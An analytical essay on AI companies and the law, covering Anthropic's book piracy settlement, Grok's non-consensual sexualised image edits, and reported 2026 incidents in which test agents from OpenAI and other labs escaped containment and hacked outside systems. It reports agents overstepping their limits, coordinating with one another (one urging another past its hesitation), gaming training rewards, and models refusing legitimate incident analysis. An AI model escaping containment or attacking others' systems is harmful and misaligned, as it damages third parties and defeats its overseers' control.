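Anthropic could have bought books from the start, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to avoid a "legal/practice/business slog". In early 2021 a co-founder, Ben Mann, downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books. That June he took at least five million copies from the pirate site Library Genesis, or LibGen. In July 2022 the company took at least two million more from the Pirate Library Mirror. Anthropic knew all three collections were pirated.

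Anthropic later became "not so gung ho" about training on these books, for legal reasons, but it kept them. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had worked on Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world". Turvey sent an email or two to major publishers about licences and let the conversations lapse. His team then spent many millions of dollars on millions of printed books, often second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Three authors sued Anthropic in August 2024.

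American judges decide whether copying is fair use by weighing its purpose, the kind of work, how much of it was copied and the effect on the market for it. Alsup applied these factors separately to three things Anthropic had done.

Judge Alsup ruled that training Claude on the books was fair use. He compared it to a person reading widely and then writing something new, and noted that the authors who sued did not claim that Claude gave users copies of their work. They also feared that people would use AI to write large numbers of competing books. Alsup answered that they could make the same complaint about schools, since teaching children to write well also leads to competing books.

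Scanning the printed books was fair use too, because each digital file replaced a paper copy that Anthropic had bought and destroyed.

Judge Alsup ruled that keeping the pirated library was not fair use. Each pirated copy replaced one Anthropic could have bought, and the company meant to keep the books "forever", including those it had decided never to train on. Alsup ordered a trial on the pirated copies and said that buying a book later would not excuse stealing it, though it might reduce the damages.

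### From $362 million to $72 billion

Anthropic agreed to settle before the trial. A different judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, approved the deal in July 2026 (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026). The settlement covers 482,460 works. Under US law, authors can claim statutory damages without proving what they lost. These damages are $750 to $30,000 a work in ordinary cases and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful.

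| | Per work | For 482,460 works |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary statutory minimum | $750 | $362 million |
| Settlement | about $3,100 | $1.5 billion |
| Maximum for wilful infringement | $150,000 | $72 billion |

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement* (2025) reports that Anthropic's lawyers had told the court the company felt "inordinate pressure" to settle, because a trial could have cost it as much as $1 trillion. Seven million copies at $150,000 each come to $1.05 trillion, but many of those copies were duplicates or didn't qualify for statutory damages, so $72 billion is a better estimate of the worst case. Even an award of that size was unlikely. Martínez-Olguín noted that courts have questioned whether enormous awards to a large class are constitutional, and the authors might have lost at trial and received nothing.

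The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) requires Anthropic to pay two instalments of $300 million and two of $450 million. The instalments are due even during an appeal, and a large share sale would make the later ones due sooner. Anthropic must also destroy its pirated copies. In return, the authors and publishers give up their claims over past copying and training, but not over anything Claude writes or anything Anthropic did after August 25, 2025.

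Two law firms appealed in August because the judge had excluded them from the $101 million in lawyers' fees, as reported in Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ*. A class member who objected to the settlement filed an appeal on August 31, twelve days after the deadline. In September the two sides agreed that the settlement had taken effect unless a court allowed a late appeal, according to PayAuthors' *Bartz v. Anthropic settlement* (2026).

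Payments began more than five years after the first downloads. Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* announced that initial payments of $2,203.56 per work would begin on November 23, 2026. The rest is due after Anthropic makes its final payment into the fund, which it must do within 30 days of its mid-November stock market listing. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Bartz Class Counsels says payouts on or before Nov. 15* (2026) estimates the second payment at about $930 per work.

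### Eight days of revenue

Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported. That is about $185 million a day, so the settlement equals roughly eight days of revenue. There are reasons to be careful with this comparison, which makes the settlement look like a trivial business expense.

Despite that revenue, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter. It was also much smaller when it agreed to pay. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion, less than the settlement.

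More importantly, whether a penalty deters offenders depends on what they gain, not on how rich they are. A millionaire has no reason to risk a likely £500 fine to save £20 on a car park. Suppose buying and scanning a second-hand book costs $20. Anthropic could then have replaced all seven million pirated copies for $140 million, less than a tenth of what it is paying. If a penalty should equal the harm divided by the chance of getting caught, $3,000 would be enough for a $20 book even if authors caught only one pirate in 150.

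But piracy also saved time. If it moved the company's whole growth forward by eight days, the company would eventually take in about $1.5 billion more, at its 2026 rate of revenue. If a fifth of revenue were profit, piracy would have to save about 40 days for the extra profit to cover the settlement. Anthropic didn't start buying printed books in bulk until almost three years after it downloaded pirated books from LibGen, so a saving of 40 days is easy to believe.

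However, Anthropic told the court that it had not used any of the LibGen or Pirate Library Mirror books to train a model it released commercially. The books may still have helped its researchers learn what to train on, but we can't say how many days that saved.

The settlement also came too late to influence the original decision to pirate books. In 2021 Anthropic was a new company with no product. If a court had ordered it to pay $1.5 billion then, it would probably have gone bankrupt, and its owners would have lost only what they had invested. Before anyone sued, its lawyers' concerns about legal risk apparently helped move Anthropic from pirating books to buying them, but it kept the pirated copies.

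### Who was left out

The 482,460 works amount to about 7 per cent of the seven million copies. The share of distinct books is higher because the pirate libraries held many duplicates. Anthropic had five copies of Andrea Bartz's novel *The Herd*, for example. But most of the difference between the two figures comes from the eligibility rules. A book needed a standard identification number and had to be registered with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication. The registration also had to come before the download or within three months of publication.

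These rules excluded many self-published and foreign authors, who often don't register in the United States. Several Italian publishers unsuccessfully asked the judge to widen the class. Books that appeared only in Books3 were also left out. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* quotes an author whose publisher failed to register three books. That author gets nothing for those three and has to share the money for two registered books with the same publisher.

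Authors outside the class can still sue. But unless their copyright was registered in time, they generally can't claim statutory damages or their lawyers' fees. They would have to prove what they lost or what Anthropic earned from their book, and hardly anyone would hire a lawyer to recover the price of one copy.

Those inside the class did much better. The administrator reached potential claimants for 99.5 per cent of the works, and by April 2026 people had claimed 91.3 per cent of them. According to Writer Beware, typical class actions have claim rates below 10 per cent. However, *Widespread Problems as Authors Receive Anthropic Settlement Notices* (Hershberger, 2026) reported trouble with the notices in September, and claimants who disagree about how to split the money for a work must wait for a later payment.

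For most trade books still under contract, the author and publisher split the money equally. Writer Beware calculates that Bloomsbury, with 14,087 listed titles, would receive about $21 million. Many authors resent the split because they think piracy and AI training hurt them more than publishers. But publishers also lose sales to piracy, and their contracts often provide for an equal split of money from copyright suits.

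About 350 claimants, with 1,802 works among them, opted out of the settlement in time. A group of 100 authors and publishers who opted out has since sued separately. They could win far more than $3,000 a book, but they could also win nothing.

### What other judges may decide

Because Anthropic settled, no appeals court will review Alsup's ruling in this case. The ruling doesn't bind other judges, and one of them disagreed with part of it within two days.

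In *Kadrey v. Meta*, 13 authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on books from pirate libraries. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in June 2025, but only because these authors had produced almost no evidence that Llama hurt their sales. He thought training without permission would be illegal in many cases, because a model can flood the market with competing books. He rejected Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren because teaching children to write doesn't create a product that lets one person produce countless competing works.

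Chhabria was more lenient about the piracy itself. He judged Meta's downloads by their eventual purpose, which was training, whereas Alsup had treated building a library as a separate use. Chhabria did not rule on the claim that Meta had also uploaded pirated books to others while downloading them.

The cases against Meta, Google and OpenAI were still going on in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement*. Foreign courts have also reached different results. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled that OpenAI had infringed copyright in German song lyrics its models had memorised, while the High Court in London rejected Getty Images' claim that an image generator was itself an infringing copy.

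If Chhabria is right, the most serious harm to authors will be very hard to compensate. Suppose a romance novelist's income falls by half because readers switch to AI-written novels. Her books made up a tiny part of the training data, and the model would have written almost equally good romances without them. A court could find that training on everyone's books halved her income and still be unable to work out how much she lost because hers were copied.

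### Grok and other people's photographs

In late December 2025, users of X, xAI's social network, began replying to strangers' photographs and asking Grok to undress the people in them. Grok edited the photographs to show women in transparent bikinis or sexual poses and posted the results publicly, often under the original picture.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. Its researchers classified a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok had posted, with help from an AI system, and scaled up the results. The New York Times made a more cautious estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days.

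Both figures are so large that the exact method hardly affects our sense of the scale. But the campaign group counted pictures of people in swimwear or underwear as well as more explicit ones. It didn't examine the users' requests, so we can't tell how many of the people had agreed to the pictures. The estimate for children is based on only about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could have made it a fifth too high or too low.

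xAI limited image generation on X to paying users on January 9, 2026. Five days later, X said it had stopped Grok's account there from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. Elon Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok, and that users who made illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. In early February Reuters reported that Grok had still sexualised photographs of its journalists in response to most of their test requests, even when they told it that the person had not consented.

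X announced these restrictions about two weeks after the wave began, so building them first would probably have delayed the feature by weeks, or somewhat longer to make them work properly. That delay would have been small compared with the harm, and it is hard to see how it would have held up a cure or scientific discovery.

Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok within days and restored it after the company promised safeguards. The British regulator Ofcom and the European Commission opened investigations in January, and California's attorney general demanded that xAI stop producing the images. French prosecutors, who were already investigating X, searched its Paris offices in February. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, but the money goes to the state, not to the people in the photographs.

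In March a court in Amsterdam ordered xAI to stop Grok from digitally undressing people in the Netherlands without their consent, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day it disobeyed.

Some victims sued for damages. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, alleged in her suit that Grok had sexualised her photographs, including one taken when she was 14. xAI sued her in Texas the same day, arguing that its terms of service required her to bring her case there. A woman from South Carolina filed a proposed class action in January, and three teenagers from Tennessee filed another in March. No court had yet decided in these suits whether xAI owed anyone money.

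### The same five tests

| | Pirated books | Grok's images |
|---|---|---|
| Can the victims be found? | Yes, if the book was registered | Some of them |
| Can the loss be valued? | Roughly | Only by convention |
| Can it be undone? | Partly | Hardly, once others have copies |
| Can the company pay? | Yes, now | Very probably |
| Can victims reach a court? | Yes, as a class | With difficulty |

Finding the authors took a large mailing campaign, but every eligible book had a number, a named publisher and an entry in a public register, and there is no such register for faces. Many of Grok's victims learned what had happened because Grok replied to their own posts. Others would not know, such as a child whose picture an aunt had posted. xAI could search its records for the photographs that users asked Grok to alter and notify the people who posted them, but a notice sent to the aunt might not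 reach the child.

Courts have at least some market prices to help them value authors' losses. Publishers Weekly reports that HarperCollins licensed books to a technology company for $5,000 each, shared between author and publisher. By that measure, $3,000 is rather low, although in Alsup's view the authors had no right to charge for training and were owed money only for the piracy.

A sexual image of someone who never agreed to it has no market price. Courts do award money for pain and humiliation, but the amounts are conventions, and they are harder to set when many people share the blame. In *Paroline v. United States* (2014), a woman whose uncle had filmed his abuse of her as a child sought almost $3.4 million from a man who possessed two of the pictures. The US Supreme Court ruled that he owed only an amount that reflected his part in her suffering, which thousands of other viewers had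 also caused. Congress later required each person convicted of such an offence to pay at least $3,000. Anthropic is paying about the same amount for each book, which suggests that these fixed sums are a poor measure of how serious a harm is.

The settlement requires Anthropic to delete its pirated files but not any models, although one author asked the judge to order that too. If the company is right that its commercial models never used those files, deleting them undoes most of the wrong. Deleting Grok's images is less effective because anyone could have saved them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate found that 29 per cent of the sexualised images of children in its sample were still publicly available on X in mid-January. Since May 2026, US law has required platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a victim's request, but the victim still has to find each copy and can't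 make people forget what they saw.

The companies' finances are less of an obstacle. US law lets victims of certain sexual offences against children claim fixed damages of $150,000. If all 23,000 images showed different children and met the legal definition, damages would total about $3.5 billion. Many of the images would not meet it, and xAI is investing several times that amount in Mississippi alone. But the writers whose books Anthropic pirated were fortunate that the company prospered. If a start-up had pirated the same books and then failed, they would have had the same claim but could have collected very little.

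The two groups differ most in their access to a court. Three authors could represent the owners of nearly half a million works because Anthropic had treated all the books in much the same way. Grok's victims are harder to combine into one case, since the pictures differ and some people may have agreed to them. xAI can also argue that the users are responsible, and that the US law protecting websites from liability for what their users post covers Grok too. That argument is weaker when the company's own system made the picture. But a victim may have to spend years in court to defeat it, and a teenager in Jakarta would have to do so in a foreign country.

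The Dutch case avoided several of these problems. An organisation that helps victims of online abuse brought the case, so no individual had to be named or prove how much she had suffered. The court's order gave the victims no money, but it protected people whose photographs Grok had not yet altered.

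## Do the violations stay rare and small?

Even a harm that can't be fully repaired might be tolerable if it were rare, but some of the deliberate violations were clearly not rare. Anthropic took at least seven million pirated copies of books, and xAI increased its unpermitted turbines in Southaven from 18 to 57 in about eight months. Executives can decide to stop downloading books or installing turbines, but they have less control over how often AI agents break the law, because nobody tells the agents to do it. During tests in 2026, agents at several companies escaped the environments meant to contain them, and some broke into other organisations' computers.

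### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, using versions with fewer safeguards than its public products. Agents running on these models reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face in search of answers to the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the attack did not improve their scores.

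The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to the Attorney General of California. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another were in contact, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had asked METR to look only at events between July 7 and July 13 (Fortune, 2026), so its report covers little of what the agents did before that week.

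The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. They obtained a limited amount of private data and several sets of credentials, including some for the company's internal messaging. They also copied some private test data to a public page. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with its public models, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

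Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself. It went to the police and announced the breach on July 16, without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI says that a security alert on July 19 led it to investigate its own systems, and that it found the connection to Hugging Face the next day and told the public on July 21. But California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. In both accounts, OpenAI didn't know about the attack until days after it happened.

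OpenAI had earlier warnings. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that one of OpenAI's teams saw agents reaching the internet without permission in late May, but the company let the evaluation continue. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. Security staff repaired the affected system, and the tests resumed. OpenAI says the people in charge of the repair didn't know how much the agents had been communicating.

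The known losses from this incident were modest, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. But the losses were modest largely because the agents were looking for test answers. Someone with the same access who wanted to sabotage other companies' products could have done far more damage. One of METR's investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get".

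### What else came to light

Other companies soon reported incidents of their own. The table separates what the companies have disclosed from what others say about them. Its first six rows come from two Associated Press stories, Tucker's (2026) *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* and Condon's (2026) *OpenAI pauses training of latest models*. The last three come from a lawsuit, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, which relies on news reports for those incidents.

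| Company | What its agents did | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Hacked into three organisations during tests | Anthropic |
| Meta | Reached the internet during a test and hacked another company | Meta, which blames a "misconfiguration" |
| Google | Something similar | Google |
| OpenAI | Found keys to Department of Education data, but gathered only public information | OpenAI |
| OpenAI | Reposted public information from the US financial regulator elsewhere online | OpenAI |
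| OpenAI | Tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website | Transluce, an AI evaluator; OpenAI has not confirmed it |
| OpenAI | Got into an Australian government health database | The plaintiffs, citing the BBC |
| Anthropic | Sent Philadelphia police a false report | The plaintiffs, citing ABC News |
| Anthropic | Bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts | The plaintiffs, citing Reuters |

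California says in its complaint that OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. We don't know how serious most of these incidents were. Far fewer than 80 may have been illegal, because an agent can go outside the limits its developer set without breaking a law. Reposting public information, for example, probably isn't illegal.

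The count may also have risen partly because companies started looking for violations. Anthropic found its three intrusions only when it reviewed old tests after the attack on Hugging Face. The run of disclosures suggests that earlier claims of a clean record were unreliable, but it doesn't prove that agents suddenly became more dangerous.

### A constant rate and a growing number of runs

Suppose one test run in 10,000 ends with an agent breaking into somebody else's computer. A company that makes 10,000 runs should expect one break-in. If it makes a million, it should expect 100, even though its agents are no more likely to misbehave than before. To get back to one break-in, it would have to cut the rate to one in a million. If the number of runs grew fivefold every year, the rate would have to fall by 80 per cent every year to keep the number of break-ins the same.

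A company can therefore truthfully say that its agents almost never break the law, even as the number of victims keeps rising. OpenAI's 80 losses of control would be one in every 125,000 runs if there were 10 million runs, and one in every 1,250 if there were 100,000. The first rate sounds much safer, but OpenAI lost control 80 times in either case, and the people whose computers the agents attack have little reason to care how many other runs went well.

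The calculation also treats each run as independent, but in July hundreds of agents shared what they had found, so a single containment failure led to one large attack. A company with this problem could go months without an incident and then have a very bad week. Its average incident rate would be little help in predicting how bad that week might be.

Better containment should lower the rate, but more capable agents may raise it by finding ways out that their predecessors missed. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) reports that OpenAI upgraded its security after July, but its agents escaped again in September. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) says researchers doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents. One repeat within two months doesn't establish a trend, but anyone who expects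 such break-ins to stay rare needs a reason to think the rate will fall faster than the number of runs grows.

### California's case against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, for violating the state's Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unfair, unlawful and deceptive business practices. Public nuisance is a very old kind of claim against someone who endangers or obstructs the public, for example by polluting a river. Neither claim requires the state to prove that anyone at OpenAI wanted its agents to attack Hugging Face.

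The state mainly alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". It blames a company culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety". It says OpenAI assured the public that it monitored these tests closely, ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped, and broke its own internal policies by carrying on. It also accuses the company of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted messages.

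California still has to prove all this, though OpenAI has acknowledged some of it, including the reduced safeguards and the warning in late May. The claim about the company's culture will be harder to prove, because a company that cares about safety can also miss a warning. Internal messages showing that managers discussed the risk and chose to go ahead would be much stronger evidence than the attack itself.

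*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that, besides an injunction, the state wants the return of money that people and organisations lost and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The total penalties will depend on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, a defendant would owe $200,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. If it instead counted one violation for each of a million customers whom the company had misled about its safeguards, a defendant would owe $2.5 billion.

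OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has. According to Smalley, the company also said it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the organisations affected and set up a system for disclosing further incidents. It said it had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office, which contradicts the state's account.

OpenAI has a point about the other companies. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) also describes incidents at every major AI lab, and a company that investigates itself thoroughly shouldn't fare worse than one that keeps quiet. California could answer that it has to start somewhere and that the attack on Hugging Face was unusually serious. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that it was still the most severe event the company had seen.

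But this reply doesn't help someone who wants the state to tolerate violations because they are rare. If every major developer has the problem, it is an ordinary result of how the industry tests its agents.

### A request to stop everything

Four days before California sued, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in the same San Francisco court under the Unfair Competition Law. The four nonprofits went much further than California by asking a judge to stop all five companies from developing or deploying new models, according to AP's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

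The nonprofits rely on the break-ins and on the companies' own warnings. They quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25 per cent. They also cite Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

The nonprofits' suit depends much more than California's on what AI might do later. California can ask a judge to order better containment and point to what went wrong in July. The nonprofits have to persuade a judge that no practical safeguard would be enough, and that a court should settle a question Congress and the president have so far declined to act on. The harm they describe would be far worse than a stolen dataset, but a state court order would leave developers in other countries free to carry on.

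### Why prosecutors have trouble with agents

A person who did what OpenAI's agents did could expect a criminal investigation, but by late September the FBI had announced none. The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to knowingly access a computer without authorisation. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told Tucker that nothing suggests the companies directed their agents to enter anyone's network. He thought it would be hard to treat an agent's intention as the company's.

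The FBI's director, Kash Patel, has suggested that the bureau would concentrate on people who create models to commit crimes. Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, thinks the Justice Department has laws it could use against a company that tests its agents recklessly, and would have to decide whether to make an example of one. But even the hacking statute's provision on reckless damage applies only when the access itself was intentional, so a prosecutor could prove that OpenAI was careless about containment and still have no case under it. Legislators have ideas for closing this gap.

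Civil claims are easier because not all of them depend on intent, but they are unsettled too. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that OpenAI faced a lawsuit over its agents' attacks in September, and that Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question.

### Should foreseeable harm count as the company's own?

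Jack Nelson, a lawyer and head of information security at the software company Ivanti, compares the developer to someone who owns a tiger and doesn't lock its cage. The owner doesn't want the tiger to hurt anyone, but knows that it could. Nelson isn't sure the comparison quite fits today's models, but he thinks it's a decent way to approach the problem.

The law often holds people responsible for a decision that led to harm, even if they didn't intend the harm. A drunk driver may be too drunk to avoid a pedestrian by the time she steps into the road, but we blame him for deciding to drive. OpenAI likewise made decisions before any agent reached Hugging Face. It chose to test hacking with reduced safeguards, and it decided how much to spend on containment and monitoring and whether to resume after the outage in July. If it was reasonable to expect these decisions to lead to a break-in, it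 seems odd to excuse the company because software carried out the last step. Otherwise a company could avoid blame for almost anything by delegating it to an agent and not asking how the agent did it.

There is also a serious case against holding companies responsible for everything they can foresee. Carmakers can foresee that people will die in their cars. Responsibility depends on whether the risk was unreasonable, which is easier to judge after an accident. OpenAI has many people running many experiments, and a warning that now looks obvious may have been one of hundreds that week. The late May observation reached one team, and the people responsible for security in July apparently didn't understand it.

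Heavy penalties could also discourage testing. OpenAI ran these evaluations to find out what its models could do and what safeguards they needed before release. If a company risked prosecution whenever a test went wrong, it might test less and release models it understood poorly. It might also stop publishing reports, and much of what we know about these incidents comes from the companies.

These objections support a standard of reasonable care better than an exemption. Chemical companies also have to test explosive compounds, and we expect them to do it behind a thick wall. How much a developer should have foreseen also changes with experience. The agents' first escape may have surprised OpenAI, but the warning in late May made the July attack easier to foresee. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several such signs.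 By September every developer had read about Hugging Face, and none could plausibly claim not to know that an agent might do this.

If a criminal conviction is meant to condemn, there is good reason to reserve it for developers that knew of a serious danger and ignored it. Civil courts can deal with those that were only careless.

### How much time the break-ins cost

Weak containment saves time only if nothing goes wrong. After the July attack, OpenAI stopped some of its research systems from running code or using the internet, paused one important kind of training on its newest models for two weeks, and put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the security work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring now adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power that the monitored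 systems use. Forlini's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026) reports that the attack was costing the company millions of dollars by early August.

OpenAI began its second pause in September, after the new escape and after discovering how its agents had behaved on government websites. The pause lasted 11 days and ended on October 1, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). OpenAI announced on October 23 that it had resumed training with tighter security and no internet access (Reuters, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). Together, the two pauses stopped important training for about 25 days.

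We can't blame the break-ins for all 25. OpenAI also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking, so it would have had to improve its security anyway. Building a safer test environment takes as long before an attack as after one. The attack added investigations, lawsuits and the disruption of stopping work already under way. OpenAI remained among the leading developers despite the lost weeks.

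Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, said in August that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios. Fortune (2026) reported that by early September Anthropic had also paused some training, which suggests that OpenAI wasn't just being cautious.

A company deciding how much to spend on containment should therefore account for the time it could lose to a pause. Suppose proper containment would delay a test by three days, and skipping it carries a one-in-ten chance of an incident that stops work for 25 days. Skipping it saves three days and loses 2.5 on average, so a company that cares only about speed would take the risk. If the chance rises to one in five, the average loss is five days, which is more than the company saves. But the calculation leaves out Hugging Face, which had to deal with the attack whether or not OpenAI saved time.

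### Agents that refuse to break the law

Developers could try to build agents that are inclined to obey the law, rather than rely on external restrictions to stop them from breaking it. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose that agents in high-stakes settings should be loyal to the people they work for only within the law. Such an agent would refuse illegal orders, and would also refuse to use illegal means to carry out lawful ones.

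Older proposals of this kind usually assumed that programmers would have to translate each law into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because current models can read statutes, look up cases and reason about them. They want the law to impose duties directly on AI agents and to require developers to design agents to fulfil them. They would keep liability for developers and users, but they think it is a weak safeguard in some places, above all in government, where officials and the state are often immune from lawsuits. A government staffed by agents that obey any order would be much more prone to tyranny than one staffed by people who sometimes refuse.

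The attack on Hugging Face shows why agents need more than the ability to understand the law. In reasoning that OpenAI published, one agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and possibly risky, then returned to the goal of finding a solution. Another agent recognised that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems and paused, until a second agent told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. OpenAI also found that its training had rewarded some forms of cheating. A developer that wants law-following agents has to make sure that training never rewards breaking the rules, and it can only do that if it notices when an agent breaks them.

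Testing creates another problem. O'Keefe and colleagues are mainly concerned with agents in use, but these break-ins happened while OpenAI was deliberately running models with fewer safeguards to see how well they could hack. An agent that refuses to hack can't take that test, so the requirement would have to be that it attacks only computers its testers own. That is much narrower than obeying every law, and probably a good place to start.

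Agents can also refuse too much. When Hugging Face's security team tried to use leading AI models to analyse the attack, the models' safety filters blocked the work because the evidence was full of malicious code. The team had to switch to a model it could run on its own computers. A law-following agent would have to distinguish an attacker from a victim studying the attack, even though both may send it the same text.

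Unsettled law is harder still, because an agent can't know in advance which view an appeals court will adopt. Two federal judges, for example, disagreed about parts of the case for training on pirated books. An agent that refused whenever a court might find something illegal would block a great deal of lawful work, but one that accepted any reading a lawyer could defend would hardly restrain its employer. O'Keefe and colleagues reduce this difficulty by emphasising core parts of constitutional and criminal law, which are often clearer than the fair-use rules, so an agent could easily tell that breaking into a stranger's computer is illegal.

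The companies would also have to accept agents that sometimes refused their instructions. An agent designed to follow copyright law strictly would not have downloaded Library Genesis for Anthropic, and one that followed the Clean Air Act might have declined to schedule xAI's turbines. A developer that thinks speed can excuse a violation has an obvious reason not to build such agents, so the proposal is unlikely to achieve much unless the law requires them.

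## Can the law move faster instead?

Only legislators can make every developer build agents that refuse illegal orders, and legislators are slow. Companies that break an old rule often use that slowness as an excuse. Whether the excuse is good depends on how the law has fallen behind and whether a lawful route would have been quick enough.

### Three ways for law to fall behind

An old law may forbid something harmless. Regulators wrote American car safety standards on the assumption that every vehicle had a driver. When the company Nuro designed a small delivery vehicle with no room for people, the standards still required mirrors and a windscreen.

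The law may instead fail to cover something harmful, which is a reason to write new rules. Until California's law on frontier AI took effect in January 2026, no American law specifically required a developer to report that it had lost control of a model. A company that kept quiet about this broke no law, so it had no lawbreaking to justify, although it might have had to justify the harm.

Old law may also be unclear. In Johnson (2026), *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, the law professor Paul Ohm suggests replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the July attack. He thinks they would then read like an indictment. But Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, would not bring charges under the current hacking law, which requires intent. Unclear law may make a company less blameworthy, but it doesn't show that the rule is obsolete.

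A company has any grounds to claim that it may break a law only if the law forbids something harmless. Defenders of AI companies tend to describe every dispute as if it involved such a law. But the Clean Air Act still addresses a real harm even though it is older than chatbots, because a turbine that powers AI chips gives off the same exhaust as one that powers a car factory.

### The Collingridge dilemma

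In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British academic David Collingridge explained why it is hard to regulate a technology at the right moment. While a technology is new, governments could easily change its course but know too little about its effects to choose well. By the time they know enough, so many people depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

Supporters of permissionless innovation argue that early rules will mostly be mistaken, so governments should let companies experiment and correct the problems later. Opponents reply that by then it may be too late to correct them.

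Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has taken both positions at different times. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he recalls that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic already feared that AI might help make biological weapons or escape control, but couldn't tell what form the danger would take or how to test for it. A detailed law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the worst risks. Anthropic therefore supported laws that required developers to disclose their safety procedures, tests and serious incidents, so that legislators could write more precise rules once they had evidence.

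The European Union's experience supports some of this caution. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, and legislators then had to add rules for general-purpose models. In June 2026 the European Parliament voted by 423 to 57 to postpone the duties on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, because the technical standards and other support weren't ready. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), these duties will apply from December 2027, more than six and a half years after the proposal, or from August 2028 for AI used as a safety component in products covered by the EU's product safety laws.

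The same vote banned AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, less than six months after Grok began altering photos of strangers on X to undress them. Legislators can evidently act fairly quickly when they know exactly what they want to stop.

But waiting works only if someone collects the evidence and governments act on it promptly. By June 2026 Amodei thought that the risks were clear enough for binding rules and that governments' first steps were "at least a year out of step" with the technology. Waiting also fails when a decision can't be reversed. For example, a developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can't recall the copies.

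Legislators can reduce the problem by making the details of a law easier to change than the law itself. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and would let officials adjust that threshold without a new statute (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes that laws define acceptable behaviour and leave the method of proving it to technical standards, which experts can revise more often. The paper warns that established companies may capture the standards.

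The dilemma is about when to write new rules, and it does not justify ignoring existing ones. When a company breaks the law to grow faster, as Uber did, it makes the dilemma worse because more people come to depend on its product before anyone has studied the effects.

### How a regulatory sandbox works

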